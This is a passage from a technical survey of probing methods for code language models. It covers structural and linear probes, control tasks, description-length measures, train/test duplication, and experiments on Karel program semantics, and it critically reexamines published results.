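A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the entries of h. If it succeeds, a later layer of the model could extract the property with a single matrix multiplication, and the probe had little room to compute the answer itself. Failure is less informative because the hidden state may still contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Suppose one direction in the hidden state records whether `x` is an integer and another records whether `y` is. A linear probe can read either fact, but not whether the two agree, because no weighted sum is high for both "yes, yes" and "no, no" and low for the mixed cases.

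A nonlinear probe would find the agreement, but it might compute that agreement from the two separate facts, which the model may never combine. It also has far more parameters than a linear one. The probe in *Beyond Syntax* (North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, 2025) has one hidden layer a quarter as wide as the input, which means more than four million weights for LLaMA 2 7B.

Some properties relate two tokens, such as whether the `s` in `return s` gets its value from `s = s + x`. To predict them, the probe receives both hidden states, usually concatenated. A linear probe is a poor choice here because its score, w₁·hᵢ + w₂·hⱼ, just adds one number for each token. It can learn that both tokens look like variables, but it cannot test whether they are the same variable. That comparison requires a term that multiplies the two states, or a nonlinear layer. Ma and colleagues use a nonlinear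 classifier on pairs of code fragments for this kind of task.

Anand and colleagues' method, DirectProbe, does not train a classifier. It groups the labelled vectors into clusters so that each cluster holds one label and no clusters overlap, then assigns each test vector to the nearest cluster. The number of clusters is also informative, because one cluster per label is enough if a straight boundary separates the labels. The method removes the worry about an overpowered classifier, but it still uses the labels to build the clusters and depends on the researcher's choice of layer and position.

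### Recovering a whole syntax tree

A probe for single tokens gives a list of labels, and one for pairs gives a list of relations. Structural probes aim at the entire tree. Hewitt and Manning developed the idea for English. They learn a matrix B so that the squared distance between two transformed hidden states,

‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖²,

comes close to the number of edges between the two words in the sentence's parse tree. Knowing all the distances, one can rebuild the tree.

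The probe uses squared distance because squared distances can exactly match the number of edges between nodes in any tree. Each edge can be given its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and each node placed at the sum of the unit steps that lead to it from the root. Two nodes then differ by one unit step for each edge on the path between them. By Pythagoras, nodes three edges apart are separated by a distance of √3, and its square is 3. Unsquared distances cannot match edge counts in general. If a node has three children, every pair of children is two edges apart, and the parent would have to sit at the midpoint of all three pairs at once, which is impossible because the midpoints differ.

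Code adds a difficulty. In an English dependency tree every node is a word, but in a syntax tree the tokens are only the leaves. The loop in `total` is an inner node with a label and no hidden state of its own. Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, solved this by turning the tree into facts about neighbouring tokens. They first add filler nodes until every inner node has two children. Then, for each gap between neighbouring tokens, they record the height and label of the lowest node that contains both. For the expression `s + x > 0`, this gives:

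| Gap | Height | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `s` and `+` | 2 | addition |
| `+` and `x` | 1 | filler |
| `x` and `>` | 3 | comparison |
| `>` and `0` | 1 | filler |

The tree can be rebuilt by cutting the expression at the highest gap, between `x` and `>`, labeling the cut "comparison", then repeating this within each part and removing the fillers. A separate list covers single-token constructs, such as `break`.

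The probe predicts the height of the gap between tokens i − 1 and i as ‖Bhᵢ₋₁ − Bhᵢ‖². Only the order of the heights matters for rebuilding the tree, so training penalises a pair of gaps when the predicted height of the higher gap does not exceed that of the lower by at least 1. The probe predicts the label by comparing the vector Bhᵢ₋₁ − Bhᵢ with one learned vector per label and choosing the best match. Another penalty, ‖BBᵀ − I‖², keeps the rows of B close to unit length and at right angles to one another, so that B acts as a projection onto a subspace whose dimension is the number of rows.

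Hernández López and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 programs in each of three languages and tested it on 4,000. A predicted construct counted as correct if its label, first token and last token were all correct. The F1 score combines precision, the share of predicted constructs that are correct, with recall, the share of true constructs that the probe finds. For Python, the best models, GraphCodeBERT and CodeBERT, reached 0.75. Both are small transformers from 2020 and 2021 that read code in both directions. An untrained copy of CodeBERT's layers reached 0.37, and the starting vectors alone reached 0.36. The probe worked best with a subspace of between 64 and 128 dimensions, out of 768. Larger subspaces did worse because, as the number of rows nears 768, B becomes a rotation, which preserves all distances and so keeps the information unrelated to syntax.

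The best model's F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.37 for the untrained network, is good evidence that trained hidden states carry a lot of syntax, but it is well short of recovering whole trees. RoBERTa, which was trained on books and Wikipedia, still reached 0.68, slightly more than CodeBERTa, which was trained on code. About four fifths of the best model's lead over the untrained network therefore doesn't require training on code. Brackets, punctuation and English-like keywords may account for much of that share.

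Ma and colleagues object in principle to distance-based probes, for two reasons. The stronger is that the number of edges depends on how a grammar nests its constructs, and two parameters of one function can be as far from each other as from an unrelated `return`. The other rests on an example in which a variable `a` in a condition is two edges from its neighbour `b` and four from another `a` in the `return` statement, yet CodeBERT's hidden states for the two `a`s are closer together (65.78) than those for `a` and `b` (85.45). This example does not count against structural probes, because it measures distances between the full vectors, and a structural probe learns B to strip out information such as a variable's name. The method has remained in use, and *CoHalLo* (2025) applies the AST-Probe representation to locating errors in generated code.

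### Syntax and types in transformers

Most early studies found that small code transformers encode syntax well. Hernández López and colleagues describe work by Karmakar and Robbes, who predicted a program's length and complexity from hidden states, and by Troshin and Chirkova, who predicted the depth of tokens in the syntax tree. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, reached a similar view without a probe. They swapped the two branches of an `if` statement and hid the comparison operator, which changed the right answer from `==` to `!=`. The models usually restored the correct operator in both versions, and renaming the local variables reduced accuracy by at most about 4%. This test avoids the question of what a probe learns by itself, but it measures only the models' outputs.

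Ma and colleagues compared how well probes predicted several properties of code from the hidden states of seven models, using Matthews correlation, a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Whether two fragments belong to the same syntactic unit was easiest to predict from shallow layers, and the small models scored above 0.7. The role of a single token, such as whether a bracket encloses a condition or a list of arguments, was easiest to predict from deep layers. Control flow, meaning which statement can run directly after which, scored lower than the other two program relations they tested, data dependence and control dependence.

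The question of which layer encodes syntax has no single answer. AST-Probe did best in the middle layers, while Yin and colleagues found a U-shaped curve across layers for node types. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, probes for what a program is about did best slightly past the middle of CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, and probes for its programming language did well in almost every layer. These studies predict different things from different vectors, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

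North and colleagues asked whether a model represents a concept the same way in different programming languages. In LLaMA 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B, they looked for attention heads that always put their highest weight on a variable's declared type when processing its name. Each model had heads that did so in Python, Java and Go. Probes on the residual stream after these heads predicted the type almost perfectly in the language they were trained on. In the other two languages, accuracy was 95% or higher for the two larger models and between 72% and 99% for Pythia. When the team set the heads' outputs to zero, the accuracy of most probes fell steeply, so the heads carry the type to the variable's name. The team did not measure how this changed the code the models would write.

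*Beyond Syntax* mentions function scope in its abstract, but it reports results only for variable types and lists scope as future work. Even the test for types is easy, because the declaration states the type right beside the name and `int` is spelled the same in all three languages. A head that copies the nearby type word would produce much of the transfer, even if the model had no representation of integers shared across the languages.

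Gorgone and Carcassi's untyped Python removes that shortcut, because the model has to infer the type from a value such as `30328` or from how the code uses that value. The table gives their probes' accuracy minus the accuracy on a control task with random labels, in percentage points. The maximum should be 87.5, because guessing among eight types is right 12.5% of the time.

| Trained on | Tested on | Argument type, CodeLlama-7B | Argument type, SantaCoder-1.1B | Result type, CodeLlama-7B | Result type, SantaCoder-1.1B |
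|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Java | 87 | 87 | 91 | 83 |
| Untyped Python | Untyped Python | 84 | 85 | 44 | 40 |
| Java | Untyped Python | 73 | 64 | 4 | 15 |
| Untyped Python | Java | 47 | 73 | 45 | 53 |

A probe trained only on Java can predict the argument's type in Python programs with no type words, which is strong evidence that the model represents argument types at least partly the same way in both languages. The type of the function's result is harder to predict because the model must first work out which function fits the argument. A probe trained on Java is almost useless for predicting result types in untyped Python. One entry, 91, exceeds the stated maximum, so small differences are weak evidence.

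In a third task, the probe had to predict which of the two functions belongs in the gap. Its accuracy was close to 100% in Java, but in untyped Python it was only about 62% for CodeLlama and 54% for SantaCoder, where guessing gives 50%. Yet the CodeLlama probe trained on untyped Python scored about 79% on Java. Training had evidently found a useful direction, so CodeLlama's low score on untyped Python more likely arose because its hidden states often did not encode a choice of function in those programs.

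The types a probe recovers also depend partly on variable names. When Gorgone and Carcassi renamed every variable after a wrong type, the score for argument types in untyped Python fell from 84 to 61 for CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 for SantaCoder. Misleading names lowered scores even in Java, where the declaration states the type.

### Small networks trained on syntax trees

Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh (*DeepCodeProbe*, 2024) found much less syntactic information in a different kind of model. They probed four small non-transformer networks that take a syntax tree or a control-flow graph as input instead of program text. Two of the networks detect duplicated code and two write summaries. The probes had to predict each node's position, its children or connections, and its label.

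AST-NN and SummarizationTF scored between 8% and 15% accuracy on every part, and CodeSumDRL scored 28% to 42%. FuncGNN scored 98.5% on the connections between nodes but only about 40% on positions and labels. Majdinasab and colleagues then tested two simpler properties, whether a node has any children and its plain type. AST-NN's scores rose to at least 97.5% on the first and 61% on the second. Making the networks larger helped little. AST-NN's accuracy on C rose from about 9% to about 15% when its layers doubled in width, then fell back to 9% when they doubled again.

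Majdinasab and colleagues conclude that such models learn abstractions of syntax and do not need all of it. The low scores are weak support for this conclusion, though it may be right. For C, AST-NN's probes scored 8.65%, 8.63% and 8.65% on three quite different targets, which suggests that the probes failed to train. AST-NN also ends by pooling its input into one vector of fixed size, whereas AST-Probe uses a vector for every token. FuncGNN receives the connections as input, and its first layer may simply pass them on, which would explain its high score. Comparing it with an untrained FuncGNN would settle this.

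### How an attention threshold misled researchers

Anand and colleagues studied what code models fail to encode, using 3,000 Python functions and models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They began with attention weights, which researchers often read as a sign of which tokens a model relates to each other. Earlier studies had counted only weights above 0.3 as links between tokens, compared those links with the syntax tree, and reported the heads with the best precision.

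The threshold of 0.3 discarded all but 0.08% to 0.22% of the attention weights in five models. This is partly because the weights from one token sum to 1, so at most three can exceed 0.3, which is at most 1% of the weights in a function of 300 tokens. The more serious problem was that the surviving links in the heads with the best precision often ran from a token to the next one, and neighbouring tokens on the same line always count as syntactically related.

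Suppose a function has 100 tokens on 10 lines and 800 related pairs of tokens, and a head links each token only to the next. Of its 99 links, the 9 that cross a line break are wrong and the other 90 are correct. Its precision is 91%, which could suggest that the head follows the syntax tree, but its recall is 11% because it misses 710 of the 800 pairs.

Anand and colleagues tried other thresholds and judged heads by F-score, which falls if either precision or recall is low. A threshold of 0.05 was best for most heads. It keeps only 1% to 2% of the weights, but that is about ten times as many as the previous, higher threshold kept. Wan and colleagues had reported that the last two layers of models like CodeBERT encode syntax best, but with the lower threshold those layers scored worse than earlier ones.

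Under the new settings, the best head in a layer covered 30% to 40% of the syntactic relations and around half of the data-flow relations. Most links between keywords and identifiers were missing. In `if ignore is None`, for example, `if` attended to `is` but not to `ignore`. The team counted how many links per token one would have to add or delete to make a head's links match the program's. The count rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2 when they included relations between keywords and identifiers. The team argues that models therefore cannot follow which value decides a branch.

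This argument is incomplete because the scores describe only one head per layer. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so another one could supply the missing links.

### Whether larger models encode less

The hidden states offer a better test. Anand and colleagues applied DirectProbe to them on three tasks. The first was to determine whether a keyword and another token belong to the same construct ("siblings"). The second was to predict the distance between them in the tree, from 2 to 6 edges. The third was to determine whether data flows between two identifiers and, if so, what kind of flow it is. The table gives the last layer's accuracy on each task, averaged over the task's labels.

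| Model | Parameters | Distance, keyword to any token | Distance, keyword to identifier | Siblings, keyword and identifier | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 220M | 71% | 61% | 83% | 78% |
| CodeT5+ | 220M | 65% | 67% | 84% | 82% |
| CodeT5+ | 770M | 65% | 63% | 81% | 81% |
| CodeT5+ | 2B | 56% | 55% | 71% | 81% |
| CodeGen | 3.7B | 57% | 61% | 80% | 80% |
| Guessing | – | 20% | 20% | 50% | 33% |

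Anand and colleagues conclude that hidden states lack the information to distinguish kinds of identifiers and similar constructs, and that larger models encode significantly less about code than small ones. The first claim is too strong, because the scores are three times as high as guessing would give. The second holds for the 2-billion-parameter CodeT5+ on every task except data flow. But CodeGen, the largest model, matches the small CodeT5 on distances between keywords and identifiers and trails it by only three points on siblings.

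The models also differ in architecture as well as size. The large CodeT5+ has an encoder based on the design of a 350-million-parameter CodeGen model, and only its decoder is based on that of a 2-billion-parameter one. The smaller CodeT5+ models have a different architecture. Probing the last layer also affects the comparison. CodeGen's accuracy on distances from keywords to any token was 64% at layer 8 of 16, compared with 57% at the last layer. The smallest CodeT5+ reached 68% at layer 5, and the gap between the two models shrank from eight points to three.

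Part of the distance task may be impossible for CodeGen. Anand and colleagues point out that `if` and `var1` are two edges apart in `if var1:` but three in `if var1 == var2:`. This difference depends on the tokens after `var1`. CodeGen cannot attend to later tokens, so the hidden states of `if` and `var1` are computed without them, and no probe could recover the difference from those states. Models that attend in both directions don't have this limitation.

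The same caution applies to their claim that hidden states encode these relations nonlinearly, which is based on finding about twice as many clusters as labels. On keyword-to-identifier distance, four of the models they tested needed exactly five clusters for five labels. For siblings and data flow, each input was two hidden states joined end to end, so, as with a linear probe on pairs, a relation such as "same variable" takes several clusters even if each state encodes its own variable in the simplest possible way.

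Anand and colleagues also report that fine-tuning, meaning further training on one task, weakens the encoding of syntax, though the results vary by model. On distances from keywords to any token, a version of CodeT5 fine-tuned to write summaries scored 62%, against 71% for the original. CodeRL, a larger CodeT5 trained further with feedback from unit tests, scored 64%, the same as the model it started from.

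Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026) confirmed part of this in *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*. They gave the same three tasks to a transformer and a state space model trained on the same data. The state space model passes information along the text by convolution instead of attention. The transformer's last layers again held less information than its earlier ones. But fine-tuning the transformer to infer types improved its encoding of short-range syntax, so fine-tuning is not always harmful. Both models were the same size, so the study does not test the effect of scale.

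Other results suggest only that larger models gain little on these tests, not that they do worse. Ma and colleagues found no clear advantage for CodeLlama-7B and the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder over models a small fraction of their size. They take this to mean that the information is harder to find in a larger space, not that it is absent. Both models did best on syntactic pairs around layers 4 and 5. In Gorgone and Carcassi's study, models with 7 billion and 1.1 billion parameters encoded argument types within a language almost equally well.

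*Less Is More* (2026) still cites the strong form of this finding to argue that models of any size will be fragile at writing queries for static analysis tools. Anand and colleagues suspect that large models succeed by relying on memorised code. A low probe score is weak evidence for either view. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that, in natural-language models, the accuracy of syntax probes did not explain how well the models did on tests of syntax.

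A proper test of how size affects what code models encode would probe every layer of several models of different sizes from one family, such as Qwen2.5-Coder. It would use only relations between tokens that can be determined from the code up to the later token, because a left-to-right model has no access to the code after that point. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here does this, so the claim that larger code models encode less rests mainly on one unusual CodeT5+ model and the last layer of CodeGen.

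## Checking whether the probe learned the property by itself

A probe may score high because the model encodes the property, because the probe learned the property during its own training, or because the labels are easy to guess. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a powerful enough probe, given enough examples, can learn any task from a hidden state that preserves the whole input. For example, a parser derives the syntax tree from text alone, and a large probe could learn to do part of this.

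Easy labels are a common problem with code. Suppose a probe has to predict which construct each token belongs to. In Python, `for` nearly always belongs to a loop, with exceptions such as `[x for x in xs]`. A table that gives each token its most frequent label in the training programs therefore gets `for` right almost every time, without using the model's hidden states. It does worse on `s`, which can belong to an assignment, an addition or a return. The figures below are invented for illustration.

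| Kind of token | Tokens in test | Table correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords such as `for` | 200 | 196 | 198 |
| Operators and brackets | 400 | 320 | 376 |
| Names such as `s` | 400 | 164 | 336 |
| All | 1,000 | 680 | 910 |

The probe is right 91% of the time and the table 68%, so only the 23-point difference can be evidence about context. Names account for three quarters of that difference and keywords for almost none. The difference may come from the hidden state carrying a copy of the previous token, which would be enough to show that the `s` in `return s` belongs to a return. A table of token pairs is therefore a stricter baseline.

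Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, built a simple baseline for each of eight tasks. For a token's path from the root of the syntax tree, the baseline predicts the most frequent path for that token. For data flow, it predicts the most frequent relation between the two tokens. For the depth of a whole tree, it uses a linear fit on the number of tokens, since longer programs tend to have deeper trees.

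Small code transformers clearly beat these baselines on syntax, variable scope and data flow. But they barely beat a word-count classifier at judging readability or at telling correct solutions to a contest problem from wrong ones. On these two tasks, BERT, a model trained on ordinary text, did about as well as the code models. *INSPECT* (2023), which compares BERT with eight code models on 15 tasks, also reports that BERT is competitive on some tasks. A good score on a task where BERT is competitive is therefore poor evidence that a model learned the property from code.

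### Untrained networks and random labels

An untrained network has the same architecture as the model but random weights. Its attention still mixes information from different tokens, so probing it shows what score that mixing and the probe's own learning can produce. In AST-Probe, Hernández López and colleagues kept CodeBERT's trained starting vectors and randomised only the layers above them, so their untrained baseline also includes whatever those vectors contribute. The best F1 they report is higher for Go (0.82) than for Python (0.75), but the untrained network also scores higher on Go (0.47 against 0.37). The gain from training is therefore slightly smaller for Go, so its higher F1 doesn't by itself show that models encode Go's syntax better.

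Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how well a probe can memorise. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it the same wherever the word occurs. In code, `for` might get the label "return" and `s` the label "loop" in every program. The labels have no connection with syntax, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the token and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

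selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, with probes for English parts of speech.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

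The large nonlinear probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one. Its 97.3% on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the usual way to restrain a probe, but it did not help reliably.

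Selectivity can also change a comparison between networks. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. The probe on the untrained network relied more on word identity.

The untrained network's selectivity of 20.6 also shows that high selectivity does not prove that a model learned to use context. The network received ELMo's trained word vectors, which are similar for similar words, so a linear probe can learn "noun" from them far more easily than a random label. When a table of tokens would also do well, high selectivity is weaker evidence than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. The survey treats it as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

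How the labels are randomised also matters. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* retrained its probes on labels shuffled across all examples. Such labels follow no rule that could carry over to new examples, so even a probe that can memorise a label for every token should score near chance. Shuffling can therefore expose a faulty evaluation, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity to memorise, as Hewitt and Liang's control does.

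A control should also target the cue that the probe might exploit, which may not be the token. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat the second control by an average of 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe for nesting depth in code would need a similar control for indentation.

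### Whether memorising is a fault

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue against choosing probes by selectivity. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. But part of knowing a language is memorised, as is part of knowing Python, where `def` begins a function only by convention. They recommend the most accurate probe available, however large, because a less accurate one underestimates the information in the hidden state.

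*Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with a learned prompt. This probe reached 74.48% on a random-label control for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's explanation is that hidden states may still contain the information needed for the control task, even when its labels are random. Hidden states encode word identity, so a probe can use them to predict a label that depends only on the word.

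Pimentel and colleagues still want a baseline, and theirs is close to the table of tokens. They measure how many bits of uncertainty about the label T remain once one knows the hidden state R, and how many remain once one knows only the word W:

gain = H(T | W) − H(T | R)

For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. A word vector without context reduced it to 0.39 bits, and BERT's hidden state reduced it to 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits. In six of eleven languages the estimated gain was negative, which is impossible for the true gain because the hidden state also identifies the word. The estimates therefore partly measure how well the probes trained.

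The argument implies that if each hidden state is unique to its input, a perfect probe could reconstruct the input and compute any of its properties. The gain would then measure how much context matters in the language rather than anything about the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and suggest studying how easily a probe can extract the information, but they do not say how to measure ease.

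### How many bits the labels cost

Voita and Titov (2020) offer such a measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, two people have the hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. With eight labels and no probe, each label takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With a shared probe, a label takes 1 bit if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, and 0.15 bits if that probability is 0.9.

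The two people have to obtain the probe as well, and that is where effort enters. In the online version, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe. Both people train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K labels, a first block of t₁ examples, and pᵢ for the probe after block i, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states)

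If a probe learns the rule from a few examples, the labels in all later blocks take few bits to encode. A probe that has to memorise thousands of separate labels needs many bits per block for much longer, even if it ends up with the same accuracy. A second version of the method sends the probe's weights explicitly and includes the bits they take in the total.

Description length corrected a misleading accuracy result on ELMo's starting vectors. A probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random control (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%), but the description length was shorter for the real labels, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. The second version of the measure gave 163 and 267 kilobits, and its training procedure pruned the hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real task but left 214 and 137 for the control. Across ten probe designs for these vectors,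 accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight and description length in none.

Counting the kilobits needed to encode the labels also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. For grammatical relations between words, accuracy was 94.0% on ELMo's first layer and 90.3% on an untrained version, while the labels took 74 and 106 kilobits. Voita and Titov did not test code, but the online version of their method needs only an ordinary probe and a series of training sets of increasing size. The table of tokens is still necessary, because a probe can learn that `for` belongs to a loop from very few examples, and those labels also take few kilobits. One should compare the total with the total from the starting vectors alone, which was 175 kilobits for those grammatical relations.

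### Near-copies in the training and test programs

None of these controls helps if the test programs are copies of the training programs. Programmers copy files between projects and then change a comment or a setting, so removing exact duplicates is not enough. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, looked for near-copies by comparing the names and constants in pairs of files. Two files counted as duplicates if they shared at least 80% of their distinct names and constants, and at least 70% when repeats were counted separately.

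When Allamanis split a large Java dataset at random by file, an expected 24.1% of the test files had a near-copy in the training set. Splitting by project reduced this to 8.9%. In a collection of single Java methods, 68.7% were duplicates. A small language model for JavaScript predicted 17.7% of names correctly when the test set included files copied from training, but only 8.6% after those files were removed. Models with more capacity gained more from the copies. These were whole models rather than probes, but a large probe can presumably benefit in the same way.

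The usual remedy is to keep related programs together. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) puts each project entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, and also keeps projects whole in the folds used for tuning. It then checks whether each probe scores a vulnerable function higher than its repaired version. Since the two versions are nearly identical, the probe can't tell them apart by the project's subject.

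Leakage between training and test sets can hide a property as well as exaggerate it. This can happen when a random split separates paired examples. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), each question had two versions with opposite labels. When one version was in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe tended to give the test version the training version's label, and accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance. Keeping each pair in the same set raised accuracy to 0.56. The same risk applies when probing working programs and versions of them with a planted bug.

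### Robot states missing from the training text

A claim that a model represents what a program does, beyond how it is written, needs another kind of control. Jin and Rinard (2024) designed one in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their version had five operations (`move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `pickMarker` and `putMarker`) and no loops or conditions. Each training text contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after the program ran, followed by the program, so the model learned to write a program from examples of its effects. On 10,000 new sets of examples, 92.4% of its programs turned all five input grids into the right output grids.

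The training text never showed the grids in between. To test whether the hidden states contained information about them, Jin and Rinard recorded the model's hidden state, averaged over all layers, as it generated each operation. They also ran the partial program to get the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. They then trained probes to predict these three features. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2 for a linear probe, 79.1 for a probe with one hidden layer and 82.3 for a probe with two.

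These scores are unlikely to come from recalling training examples, because all training programs had at least six operations, yet the probes also worked on the first five steps. The linear probe got the position right 85.0% of the time after one operation and 60.1% after five, as expected if errors accumulate during a computation. Some overlap with training is still possible, because a six-operation program may contain steps that cancel out and so end where a shorter one does.

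The more serious alternative is that the hidden states contain only the starting grids and a list of the operations, and the probe learned to run the program. Jin and Rinard call this the "syntactic record" hypothesis. To test it, they kept the programs and hidden states, changed what the operations mean, and ran the programs again to get new labels. A control with random labels could not test it, because random labels don't follow from any sequence of operations.

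| Operation in the program | Effect under "flip" | Effect under "adversarial" |
|---|---|---|
| `move` | moves forward, as before | turns left |
| `turnLeft` | turns right | turns right |
| `turnRight` | turns left | moves forward |
| `putMarker` | puts down a marker, as before | turns left |
| `pickMarker` | picks up a marker, as before | turns right |

Suppose a robot faces north with no obstacles and runs `move`, `turnRight`, `move`. Normally it ends one square north and one east of its start, facing east. Under "flip" it ends one square north and one west, facing west. Under "adversarial" it turns left, moves one square west and turns left again, so it ends facing south. If the hidden states held only a list of operations, a new probe should learn to run the list under the new meanings about as well as under the old ones.

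| Probe | Original meaning | Flip | Drop | Adversarial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 53.1 | 10.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 2.3 | 66.7 | 12.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 6.2 |

Scores fell in every case, and Jin and Rinard reject the hypothesis that the hidden states are only a syntactic record.

### Are the new meanings as easy to compute?

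The drop under "flip" shrinks as the probe gets stronger, and the drop under "adversarial" is smallest for the strongest probe. Both explanations predict this. If the hidden states hold only a list, a stronger probe is better at running it under any meaning. If they hold the robot's true position, a stronger probe is better at translating that position into the new one. Under "flip", the translation is a mirror image as long as no obstacle interferes. A small drop with a strong probe is therefore weak evidence about how much the model contributes. The score of 82.3 doesn't measure the model's contribution either, since the same kind of probe reaches 76.1 on a meaning the model never encountered. The linear probe's drops of 5.9 and 10.1 are the most informative, because it is the least able to run programs or translate positions.

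The comparison also assumes that the new meanings are no harder to compute than the old ones. "Flip" meets this assumption well because it swaps two symmetrical operations, but "adversarial" does not. Originally, two of the five operations turn the robot, one moves it, and the two marker operations affect none of the probed features. Under "adversarial", four operations turn the robot and one moves it. If the five operations are equally common, a program turns the robot twice as often, and a probe working from a bare list of operations would have to track more turns. Some of the 10.1 points could come from this extra difficulty.

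A better control would make the marker operations turn the robot and the turn operations handle markers. That changes the meaning a lot but keeps two turns, one move and two operations that don't affect the features. One could also train the same probes on an explicit list of inputs and operations, which would show how hard each meaning is to learn. The best check would be to train a second model on the adversarial language. If hidden states represent the language a model was trained on better than the other language, the drop should reverse.

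The output grids in the prompt could also cause the drop. They show where the robot ends up under the original meaning, so a hidden state that carries this information helps the original probe more than the others. In an appendix, Jin and Rinard replaced the output grids with empty ones and fed the model the original programs. The drop for "flip" almost disappeared, to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 points for the three probes. The unfamiliar prompts may have confused the model, but that can't fully explain the change, because the probe with two hidden layers still scored 82.5 for the state one step earlier, with a drop of only 0.1. The drop for "adversarial" remained between 7.0 and 12.5 points for the current state.

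So the fairer of the two comparisons depends largely on the output grids. The other still holds without them, but its two sides are not equally difficult. Together, the comparisons make it likely that the hidden states favour the true meaning to some degree, especially since the linear probe's advantage grew as the model learned to write correct programs, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

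### Predicting states ahead

Jin and Rinard also claim that the model encodes states that its program has not yet reached. They compared probes for later states with a baseline that uses the true current state as its prediction.

| Method | Current | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
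| True current state as the guess | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Only one of the six scores for future states beats the baseline, by 1.7 points. The baseline is hard to beat because it starts from the true current state, while the probes have to recover the current state from the hidden state. Jin and Rinard also argue that the baseline loses accuracy faster than the probes, but it starts at 100 and so has much more accuracy to lose.

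Even the "current" state lies slightly in the future, because it includes the effect of the operation that the model is about to write. Any model that predicts the next token must hold some information about that operation. The output grids matter again for predictions two steps ahead, because a program near its end is about to reach a state that the prompt already shows. A hidden state could encode that final state without encoding any plan for reaching it. Hiding the output grids reduced the best score for two steps ahead to 53.9, but this drop is not very informative, because the model then had no way to foresee the operations it was fed. A better baseline would combine the probe's estimate of the current state with the final state in the prompt.

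### From Karel to Python

Karel without loops or conditions is a very small language, in which every operation produces exactly one new state and its effect on the three features takes a few lines to specify. In `total`, the number of times `s = s + x` runs depends on the list, so one token can correspond to many states or to none, and a model can't represent a single value of `s` there without a particular input. The Karel model was also trained only on Karel programs, whereas models such as Llama train on many kinds of text. The experiment is good evidence that next-token training can lead a model to represent some information about unseen program states, but it doesn't show how much of Python's behaviour a large model represents.

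*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) moves closer to Python by probing six models that track a variable's value through a program. When a model predicted the wrong value, a probe could still recover the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the values present. The probe also distinguished the variable's actual value from the most recently mentioned one, a cue that would otherwise explain much of its success. However, it never did better than the model's own output scores, and in 29% to 41% of cases the recovered value was the model's second choice for the next token. Someone with access to the token probabilities could therefore have found much of this information without a probe.

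### When a probe finds nothing

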